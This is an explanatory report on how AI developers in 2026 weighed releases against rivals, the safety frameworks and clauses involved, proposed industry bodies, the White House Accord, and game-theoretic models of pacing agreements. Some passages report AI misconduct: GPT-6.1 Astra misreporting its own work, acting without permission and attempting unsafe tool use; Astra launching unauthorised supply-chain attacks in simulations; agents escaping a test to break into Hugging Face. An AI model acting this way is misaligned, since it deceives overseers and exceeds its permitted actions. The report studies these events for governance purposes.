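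On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given any model. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The release came less than a month after the first warning, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay without knowing OpenAI's earlier launch plans.

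OpenAI limited what most users could do with Astra, whereas Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, and restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools. In the example above, this is like keeping most of the 10 a month while avoiding much of the 15, though its success depends on how well the refusals and monitoring work.

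The safeguards still had drawbacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate defensive work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing power for the new monitoring at about 20%. A company that cared only about speed would not have accepted these drawbacks unless it feared that another incident would hurt it more.

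After the release, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. The simulations did not touch real systems, so they do not directly measure the harm that followed the release.

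Safety and commercial motives are again hard to separate. A company might restrict one dangerous function and sell the rest because it is worried about cyberattacks, because it wants its best model on the market quickly, or both. Anthropic had been supplying a cyber-capable model to large organisations since April, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to wait much longer.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

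Late that month, OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It announced the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference.

The new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in telling users what it had and hadn't done. It had also regressed by going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes trying to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. But according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, it was better at finishing demanding tasks without help and less inclined to give up when it met obstacles. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and avoiding "lazy" behaviour.

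OpenAI set no new date and said it would concentrate on the safety of future models. On 18 November, about seven weeks after the planned launch month began, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed GPT-6.1 Astra as a model OpenAI was holding back. OpenAI also said there that its new requirements, such as stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, were slowing its releases.

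A rival's release matters less in this case than in the other two. If another company sells a model that can attack networks, criminals can use that one instead. But a rival's release would not make GPT-6.1 Astra's users less exposed to Astra's misleading reports, so holding Astra back remains useful until OpenAI fixes the fault or replaces the model.

OpenAI probably also lost less profit than the headlines implied. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it had added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It lost only the extra sales that GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought. Those might still have been considerable, since the conference was an obvious place to launch a model for developers, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for those customers.

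Safety and commercial interest overlap almost completely here. Customers do not want a product that misreports its own work or exceeds its instructions, and an embarrassing failure soon after the Hugging Face incident could have driven some of them to a rival. OpenAI may have acted for safety reasons, but a company thinking only of its reputation could have done the same.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, made no obvious pause after either Astra decision. It continued to update its Mythos and Fable models during the autumn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It announced its six-week training delay on 30 November, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it had made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

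### Safety frameworks with clauses about rivals

Developers also describe in advance how they will make these decisions, in safety frameworks that set out which dangers to test for and which safeguards to require. OpenAI and Anthropic have both included clauses that depend on what competitors do.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with High capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well. An exception dates from April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would first do the following:

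- confirm that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this clause could change. OpenAI has called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

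Anthropic previously had stricter rules that did not depend on what competitors did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy's first version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required a temporary pause in training if capabilities outran the company's safety procedures.

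Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge on 24 February. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts its commitments about competitors in an appendix. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains three such commitments.

| Clause | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
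| OpenAI: careless rival | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements |
| Anthropic: in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic: careful rivals | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
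| Anthropic: better practice | Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The term "highly capable" applies only when Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, so the lead condition did not obviously require that decision. Five days before the announcement, the company had made clear in a revision, summarised in Anthropic (2026), that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

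Each company judges for itself whether a rival has triggered a clause. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, a designated officer interprets the policy and approves the relevant decisions. The board approves policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also receives regular risk briefings. Outside reviewers may publicly disagree with Anthropic's risk reports, but they cannot stop a release.

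### Do the clauses lead standards up or down?

In a hypothetical case, two developers have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 for strength, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. If the first two both have OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. Under the clause they could not go below 3, but the least careful developer would have set that minimum.

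OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop the fall in safeguards sooner, but it is weaker when several companies apply it separately. Once the third developer has made a danger widely available, each of the others can conclude that its own change adds little risk, and none has to consider the combined effect of all the changes.

Anthropic's clause about careful rivals works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic is at 5 and all its relevant competitors are at 8, it has to move up to 8 or delay. But if every developer had this clause and started at 5, all could stay there, as in the stag hunt, each waiting for strong evidence that the others were being careful. A single careless competitor would keep the clause from applying.

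The lead condition can delay only the leader, and only while it stays ahead. It resembles the delay in the earlier example that ends when the rival releases, except that Anthropic may stop waiting sooner, once its lead is no longer significant. A follower can therefore end the leader's restraint by catching up.

Perhaps the most likely situation is that several developers are a few months apart and one of them is careless. None of Anthropic's three clauses would then require a delay, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its rivals would be careful. It has promised only to "strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

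Even without a written clause, a developer such as Google, Meta or xAI could respond to a rival's release by revising any safeguard that the law leaves to its discretion. If a developer publishes such a clause, rivals at least know what to expect, and OpenAI's clause also requires the company to admit the change.

### The argument over unilateral restraint

Anthropic defended its revised policy with a collective-action argument. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force when leads are short, although in Gan's model one developer's restraint still achieves about a quarter of what a common limit would.

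The old pledge may also have been less firm than it sounded. One of the people who pushed for the change wrote in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had specifically mentioned doing so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The writer also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

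That impression mattered because a commitment affects rivals and employees only if they believe it. A critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. If so, besides removing the pledge, the revision gives rivals reason to wonder whether Anthropic would also revise the lead condition once it became burdensome to keep.

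Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to OpenAI's clause when the company introduced it. Under such clauses, every developer can cite the others to justify its own releases. OpenAI can point to a careless release elsewhere, Anthropic can say that a pause would let less careful companies take the lead, and their rivals can say the same of them. Each company also has limited information about the others' safeguards, so one that honestly misjudges a rival could make the same decision as one looking for an excuse.

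thezvi made a related objection to Amodei's "race to the top", the idea that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices. A company that races to stay in front also encourages its rivals to race, and by Amodei's own account it could set an example, though a weaker one, from second place. If that is right, fear of losing the lead is a weaker reason to avoid a pause than Anthropic's policy implies.

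The 2026 decisions give the critics only limited support. OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back while close rivals carried on, and Anthropic did so after dropping its unconditional pledge. But both had other models to sell in the meantime, which limited their losses from waiting. Those losses may be growing for Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November and whose investors now bear some of them. A harder test would be a case in which delaying a dangerous model left its developer with nothing competitive to sell.

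## The 2026 talks on pace and common standards

A developer that holds back alone gives up sales and may protect the public for only a few months. In 2026, several developers therefore looked for rules that would also apply to their rivals. Essays, public statements and one signed text record some of what they did, but much of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### The Frontier Model Forum and Hassabis's proposal

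Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, according to Axios' *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers* (2023) and 李. The Forum's aims already included safety and industry standards, so a new body makes sense only if it can do something the Forum does not. The new body's planners want it to take a direct part in testing models. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

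The plan for a new body dates from July 2026, when Demis Hassabis proposed an American organisation to examine leading models before their public release, according to The Straits Times. He wanted the industry to provide most of the funding because the work would need world-class specialists and a lot of computing power. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. US law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

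Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body in private when Amodei published his essay in September, according to The Information's unnamed sources.

### The employees' letter

In late July, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which sought government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Fortune explained that such tools would let outsiders verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

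The signatories therefore requested the means to slow down, which was easier to endorse than an immediate slowdown. Some went further. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that developers had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Altman had also moved somewhat closer to this position by the end of July. According to Axios, he said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

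People who endorse pacing sometimes mean different things by it. The AI Futures Project defines it as moderating when AIs above a stated capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. A company with a fast safety team might meet Amodei's condition without any delay, but it would still be bound by a limit on when a capability level may be reached.

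### What Amodei proposed on 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

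He also said he had not supported the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so he saw little use for the extra time. Current models show how alignment can fail, and he thought another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models | Each company can act alone, and Anthropic committed itself at once |
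| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government help where the law is an obstacle |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | The United States and other governments |

Anthropic's unilateral commitment made its conduct easier to check, which Amodei considered the key to verifying any later promise about pace, but it did not slow anything down. It was a sensible opening move in a stag hunt, where each developer needs assurance that the others will cooperate, and it required Anthropic to give up much less than a delay would have.

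Any limit on the pace of development depended on what rivals did. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage, and would let the United States keep its lead. Some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging", mainly because of antitrust law, which is the subject of Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Because legislation is slow, Amodei wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

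### How the other companies replied

Altman accepted embedded evaluators for OpenAI and agreed that the industry should pace frontier development. He said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. In his reply, he did not say how fast development should go, who would decide, or what would happen to a company that went faster.

Musk said "Dario is right" without committing to anything. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would address misuse by customers but not Amodei's worry about AI that builds its own successors, since a company can use a model for research without releasing it.

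Hassabis also supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. His own proposal includes common tests before release, which were part of what Amodei wanted from democratic coordination, but it does not limit the pace of research. His reported support also did not commit Google to giving evaluators employee-like access.

Zuckerberg declined, since he opposed any industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

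### Objections from Nvidia, Washington and Beijing

Jensen Huang called the warnings "irresponsible" on 14 September and said the idea of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science". Nvidia, which he runs, sells the chips that developers use to compete, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. That gives him a motive to object, but it doesn't mean he is wrong about the science.

President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, a slower pace is a loss even if it improves safety, and a deal binding only American companies would be worse than none.

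China's *Global Times*, which Alberto also quotes, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what China would gain from limits designed to keep it behind. One answer is a lower risk of a disaster that would also harm China, which may be enough for narrow cooperation. The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, and Amodei welcomed them in November.

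### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI confirmed in a statement on 15 September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. The name SAFA, the timetable and the list of functions come from anonymous sources in a 24 September report by The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that The Next Web had not independently verified that report.

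Besides its work on testing, incident reports and auditors, SAFA would specify how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made, according to 李's account of that report. For example, a shared definition of "employee-like access" would let outsiders tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their promises.

The working group has considered leaders from both political camps, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who leads the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano would bring expertise but might have conflicts of interest. Amodei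 named METR as a potential embedded evaluator, so Barnes could be advising a body that accredits organisations like her own.

SAFA's relationship with government is unsettled. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want SAFA to run its own tests as well. Others have not agreed, and the two bodies might duplicate each other's work.

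The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order won too little support inside the administration, while 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Both could be right, since the two men's opposition may have weakened support for the draft.

The planners also have to settle who counts as a frontier developer, how membership will work and what SAFA can do to a member that breaks its rules. No law would require a developer to join, so SAFA would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave, unless customers, insurers or governments made membership a condition of doing business.

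A news aggregator's later claim that SAFA has launched is doubtful. SAFA was still a plan in late September, and none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed for their companies, Sundar Pichai for Google, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Several other executives attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. One was Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft, which had helped found the Frontier Model Forum.

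The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company accepted:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems
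- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. The four layers do not limit how fast a company may develop its models.

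Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the task as complete, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. This was a small change from his earlier position, because writing standards with rivals is a form of coordination.

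### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of what they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting its controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls |
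| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The White House said the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim to" hold the board meeting. No penalty for missing a date has been made public.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to set the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but the companies and the task force had not fully defined these, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), relaying a Semafor report. The Accord's examples, such as cybersecurity, give some guidance.

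OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework had a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised it for presenting a sequence of obligations as a list, without stating the prerequisites. The same criticism applies to the Accord's timetable, although an auditor who starts early could help a company write better standards.

Companies also have to choose their auditors before SAFA or anyone else has accredited any. In June, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient auditor. It proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, according to The Decoder. The Accord has no such protection.

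### What the companies had asked for

Most of the signatories that had made detailed proposals before September accepted much less in the Accord.

| Company | Earlier public position | What the Accord gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published test results, regular risk reports, independent evaluators, government power over dangerous deployments, and later limits on pace | An outside auditor, with no duty to publish and no limit on pace |
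| OpenAI | Severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, outside audits, and safety conditions for selling to government | Outside audits |
| Google | A single organisation to test the most powerful models before release | Separate auditors, and meetings to discuss common standards |
| Meta | Each company answers for its own products | Largely this, plus an auditor, a board committee and the meetings |
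| xAI | A slower pace in general terms, though probably not slower research | No limit on either |
| Nvidia | Opposition to new rules | No new legal duty |

Anthropic's concessions are the easiest to measure, because it had published so much detail. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for laws making developers publish safety frameworks, test summaries and risk reports. The full framework would have required a risk report at least every six months, a report on any serious security incident within 15 days, and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. None of these details appears in the Accord's four layers.

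These demands were for legislation, so signing a voluntary text did not mean abandoning them. In November, Amodei argued for laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, pacing and speed limits that would prevent fully automated self-improvement. He saw the Accord as supporting steps similar to embedded evaluators. That reading is generous, because an auditor who visits occasionally could satisfy the Accord, while an embedded evaluator has continuing access.

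Meta also made concessions by accepting outside auditors and a board committee, neither of which follows from the principle that each company should look after its own products. But the Accord's opening statement, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", is close to the position Zuckerberg had taken.

### Why a deal that everyone must sign is weak

A variation on the joint-delay example shows why. Suppose three parties negotiate the strictness *s* of a common standard. Measured from the disagreement point, their gains are:

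- A: 8*s* − *s*²/2
- B: 5*s* − *s*²/2
- C: 2*s* − *s*²/2

A's ideal standard is 8, B's is 5 and C's is 2. Each would accept a stricter standard than its ideal rather than have no deal, up to 16 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C. If all three must sign, the standard cannot exceed 4, however strongly A and B want a stricter one.

The power to set the agenda matters only below that limit. If A can make a single final offer, it proposes 4, or slightly less to give C a reason to accept. If C makes the offer, it proposes 2, and the others accept because 2 is better for them than no deal. Nash's rule gives about 2.8, much closer to C's ideal than to A's. C can get this result without bargaining well, because it cares less about reaching a deal.

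A payment could produce a stricter standard. The total gain is largest at a standard of 5, where C would lose 2.5. If A paid 5 to C, all three would be better off than at a standard of 2.8. The Accord contains no such payment, at least in public.

A and B could also proceed without C. Nash's rule would then give them a standard of about 5.9, twice as strict as the one that includes C. Whether this is better depends on how much business C takes from them and how much danger it creates. The choice between SAFA and the Accord is similar. Three fairly willing companies are planning SAFA, while the Accord has six signatories, including two whose leaders had opposed new oversight.

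The White House had the strongest position in the real talks. It blocked a federal regulator by declining to issue the order. It told the three willing companies to agree among themselves, then convened a larger group and published the resulting text. Zuckerberg and Huang could not veto an executive order, but their opposition made it harder for the administration to issue one. Neither has any obvious way to block SAFA, which needs only its own members to take part. China can block global coordination by staying out.

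However, the weak terms do not prove that Meta or Nvidia insisted on them. Trump opposed a slowdown himself, so a text he was willing to sign might have been just as weak with only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the table. It is also unclear whether he would have abandoned the Accord if one company had refused. If SAFA's standards are much stricter, the wider membership probably did weaken the Accord. If they are equally vague, the three companies may want less from each other than their public proposals suggest.

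### How the threat of a law changes the deal

The limit of 4 in the example assumes that, without a deal, there would be no standard. Suppose instead that Congress would impose a standard of 6. C would lose 6 under that law, so it would sign any voluntary standard up to 6 to avoid it. If C puts the chance of the law at one half, its limit is about 5.2.

The same threat affects A differently. If the law were certain to pass, A would gain 30 from it and only 24 from a deal at 4, so it would refuse a deal that ruled out the law. If the law had an even chance of passing, waiting would be worth 15 to A, so it would sign. Anthropic did not face this choice because the Accord leaves legislation open.

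The companies may therefore have signed for opposite reasons. Anthropic could hope that voluntary audits would help bring about a law, while a company that disliked regulation could hope they would make one seem unnecessary. A vague text suits both and postpones their disagreement until someone has to decide what an auditor may inspect or when a company has failed an audit.

The legislative threat has become more concrete since September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI require limits on the growth of capabilities. The draft comes close to what Amodei asked for and goes far beyond the Accord.

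But the draft has only one named Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. A company that expects the law to fail, or to arrive too late to matter, has little reason to accept a stricter voluntary deal now.

Companies can also choose among several sets of voluntary principles. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation published guidelines for the responsible use of AI at a gathering in Britain with King Charles III and the major AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). More meetings may help the parties agree, but they also let a company show willingness to cooperate at one meeting while it resists firmer terms at another.

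### Do common standards shut out competitors?

Standards can cost smaller developers a larger share of their revenue. If testing and auditing cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. A large developer could sincerely support the standards and still benefit if the cost led a smaller rival to give up.

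Makers of open-weight models have the additional problem that they cannot supervise a model's use after release, though they can test it beforehand as thoroughly as anyone else. They therefore could not fully meet a standard that required monitoring throughout deployment, as the Accord's first layer might. Supporters of such a standard can reply that this lack of supervision is part of the danger.

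The main reply to the objection about cost is to exempt smaller developers. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should place fewer burdens on young companies that do not work at the frontier. Anthropic's June framework applies its obligations only above thresholds based at first on the computing power used to train a model. SAFA's planners likewise expect to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations.

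The exemption may not last. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time and wants to move to thresholds based on capability, which a small company could cross with a cheap but powerful model. If the danger depends on the model, there is a good safety reason to test it regardless of who made it, but the cost of testing would still fall most heavily on the small company. Sharing that cost in proportion to revenue would help, and Hassabis's proposal for industry funding could allow this.

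Exemptions also don't address the complaint of Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, about who writes the rules. If SAFA's founders choose the tests and define a frontier model while open-weight developers are outside the group, those developers may later have to meet standards they didn't help write. Some people in the industry already fear this, according to 李. The founders could give outsiders seats on the committees that write the standards, with a vote but no veto, since each additional veto would move the terms closer to what the least demanding member wants.

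## Making an agreement hold: detection, retaliation and compensation

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask what makes such an agreement so hard. Courts will not enforce most of the promises developers have made each other. A developer will keep such a promise only if rivals would notice a breach and respond, or if keeping it benefits the developer more than breaking it.

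### When repeated dealing is enough

Developers compete repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices. Suppose two developers decide each month whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If both race, each gets 3. A developer that races while the other holds back gets 10. Suppose also that each holds back until it sees the other race, and then races in every month after that.

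Let δ be the discount factor for one month. The two choices are worth:

- holding back: 6/(1 − δ)
- racing: 10 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when δ ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 3), or about 0.57. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between a month of successful cheating and a month of racing.

If the rival takes *k* months to notice, the cheater collects 10 in each of them. The condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 4/7.

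| Months of cheating before the rival responds | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.95 |

A company that discounts future money by 1% a month has a discount factor of 0.99 and passes easily. But the factor must also allow for the chance that retaliation will soon stop mattering. If there is a 15% chance each month that one developer gains a permanent lead, the factor falls to 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.84. Cheating is then worthwhile if it stays hidden for four months, but not if the rival notices within two. An agreement can therefore fail as developers approach a decisive advance, even if their payoffs and patience have not changed.

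Racing forever is harsh, and a shorter response may be enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, two months of racing outweigh the gain from one month of cheating, but four months of cheating require twelve months of racing. Long retaliation is risky when the evidence could be wrong, because an innocent developer would suffer as much as a guilty one. Racing also exposes the public to the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce. Withdrawing something from the cheater alone, such as shared computing power or a safety certificate that customers require, would punish it without creating that danger.

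### Capabilities that stay hidden until deployment

Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of a race against a safety threshold with a similar delay. New capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag *L*, and they earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival only when the developer deploys them. A developer that secretly races while its rival paces at speed *g* builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival can react.

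For a constant hazard rate λ above the threshold, their result is:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing is not stable at any lag.
- If λ is at least that high but below (1 − *g*)α, pacing can be stable only if the lag is no longer than a cutoff, *L*\*.
- If λ is (1 − *g*)α or higher, pacing can be stable at every lag.

The cutoff is the lag at which secret racing is worth exactly as much as pacing. As a multiple of current annual profit, secret racing is worth

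(1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*,

where *a* = *r* + λ − α + β*g* and *b* = *r* + λ − α + β. The first term is the profit earned while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit after it starts to race. With the values used earlier (α = 0.5, β = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4), pacing is worth 4, which gives these cutoffs:

| Hazard rate per year | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
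|---|---|
| 0.15 | None |
| 0.16 | 5 months |
| 0.18 | 16 months |
| 0.20 | 31 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Anthropic held back Mythos for roughly four months. With these numbers, a lag that long would rule out pacing only if the danger were barely high enough to justify it. Real lags may do more damage than the model implies, because it assumes that capabilities are harmless and unprofitable until deployment. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, and developers already use unreleased models in their own research.

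Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag. A shorter lag makes pacing possible in more cases, but the developers still have to expect each other to pace.

*Racing to Ruin* deals with a different decision, in which each developer can only stop permanently. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Faster news removes that outcome but tempts each developer to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

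Trust matters too, because a developer may suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, better monitoring can at first make matters worse. If developer A will soon learn whether developer B has stopped, A loses little by waiting to find out, so A does not stop first, and B reasons the same way. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A common stopping date might help, since neither developer would have to wait for the other to go first.

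### What each promise allows others to see

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not to release a model before a date | A public launch, or reports from customers | Access for selected customers, and use inside the company |
| Not to allow a use | Contracts, usage logs and records of blocked requests | Use on systems that the supplier cannot see |
| Not to train faster than an agreed pace | Training plans, compute records and tests of unreleased models | Better methods, and research done by AI |

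A promise about a release date is the easiest to check, provided the developers define what counts as a release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations while withholding it from the public, so honest parties could disagree about whether it had released the model.

A restriction on use is harder to verify because rivals can see neither the contract nor the customer's conduct. An auditor could read the contract for them, but whether anyone can check the conduct depends on how the supplier delivers the model. For example, OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement with the Pentagon leaves records that a model running on the customer's own machines might not.

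Training speed is the hardest to observe, though computing power limits what a developer can hide. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of capacity for 90 days. The run performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Hiding the same run on 5% of the chips would take 1,800 days, or nearly five years. Records of chips, electricity and running time could therefore expose a large secret run.

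They would not show how much the developer learned from it. If a new method halves the computing power needed, a developer can keep to a limit on compute and still advance faster than the agreement was meant to allow. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* addresses part of this problem. It includes guidance from the evaluation organisation on measuring how far AI automation speeds up capability growth inside a company.

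### Auditors and embedded evaluators

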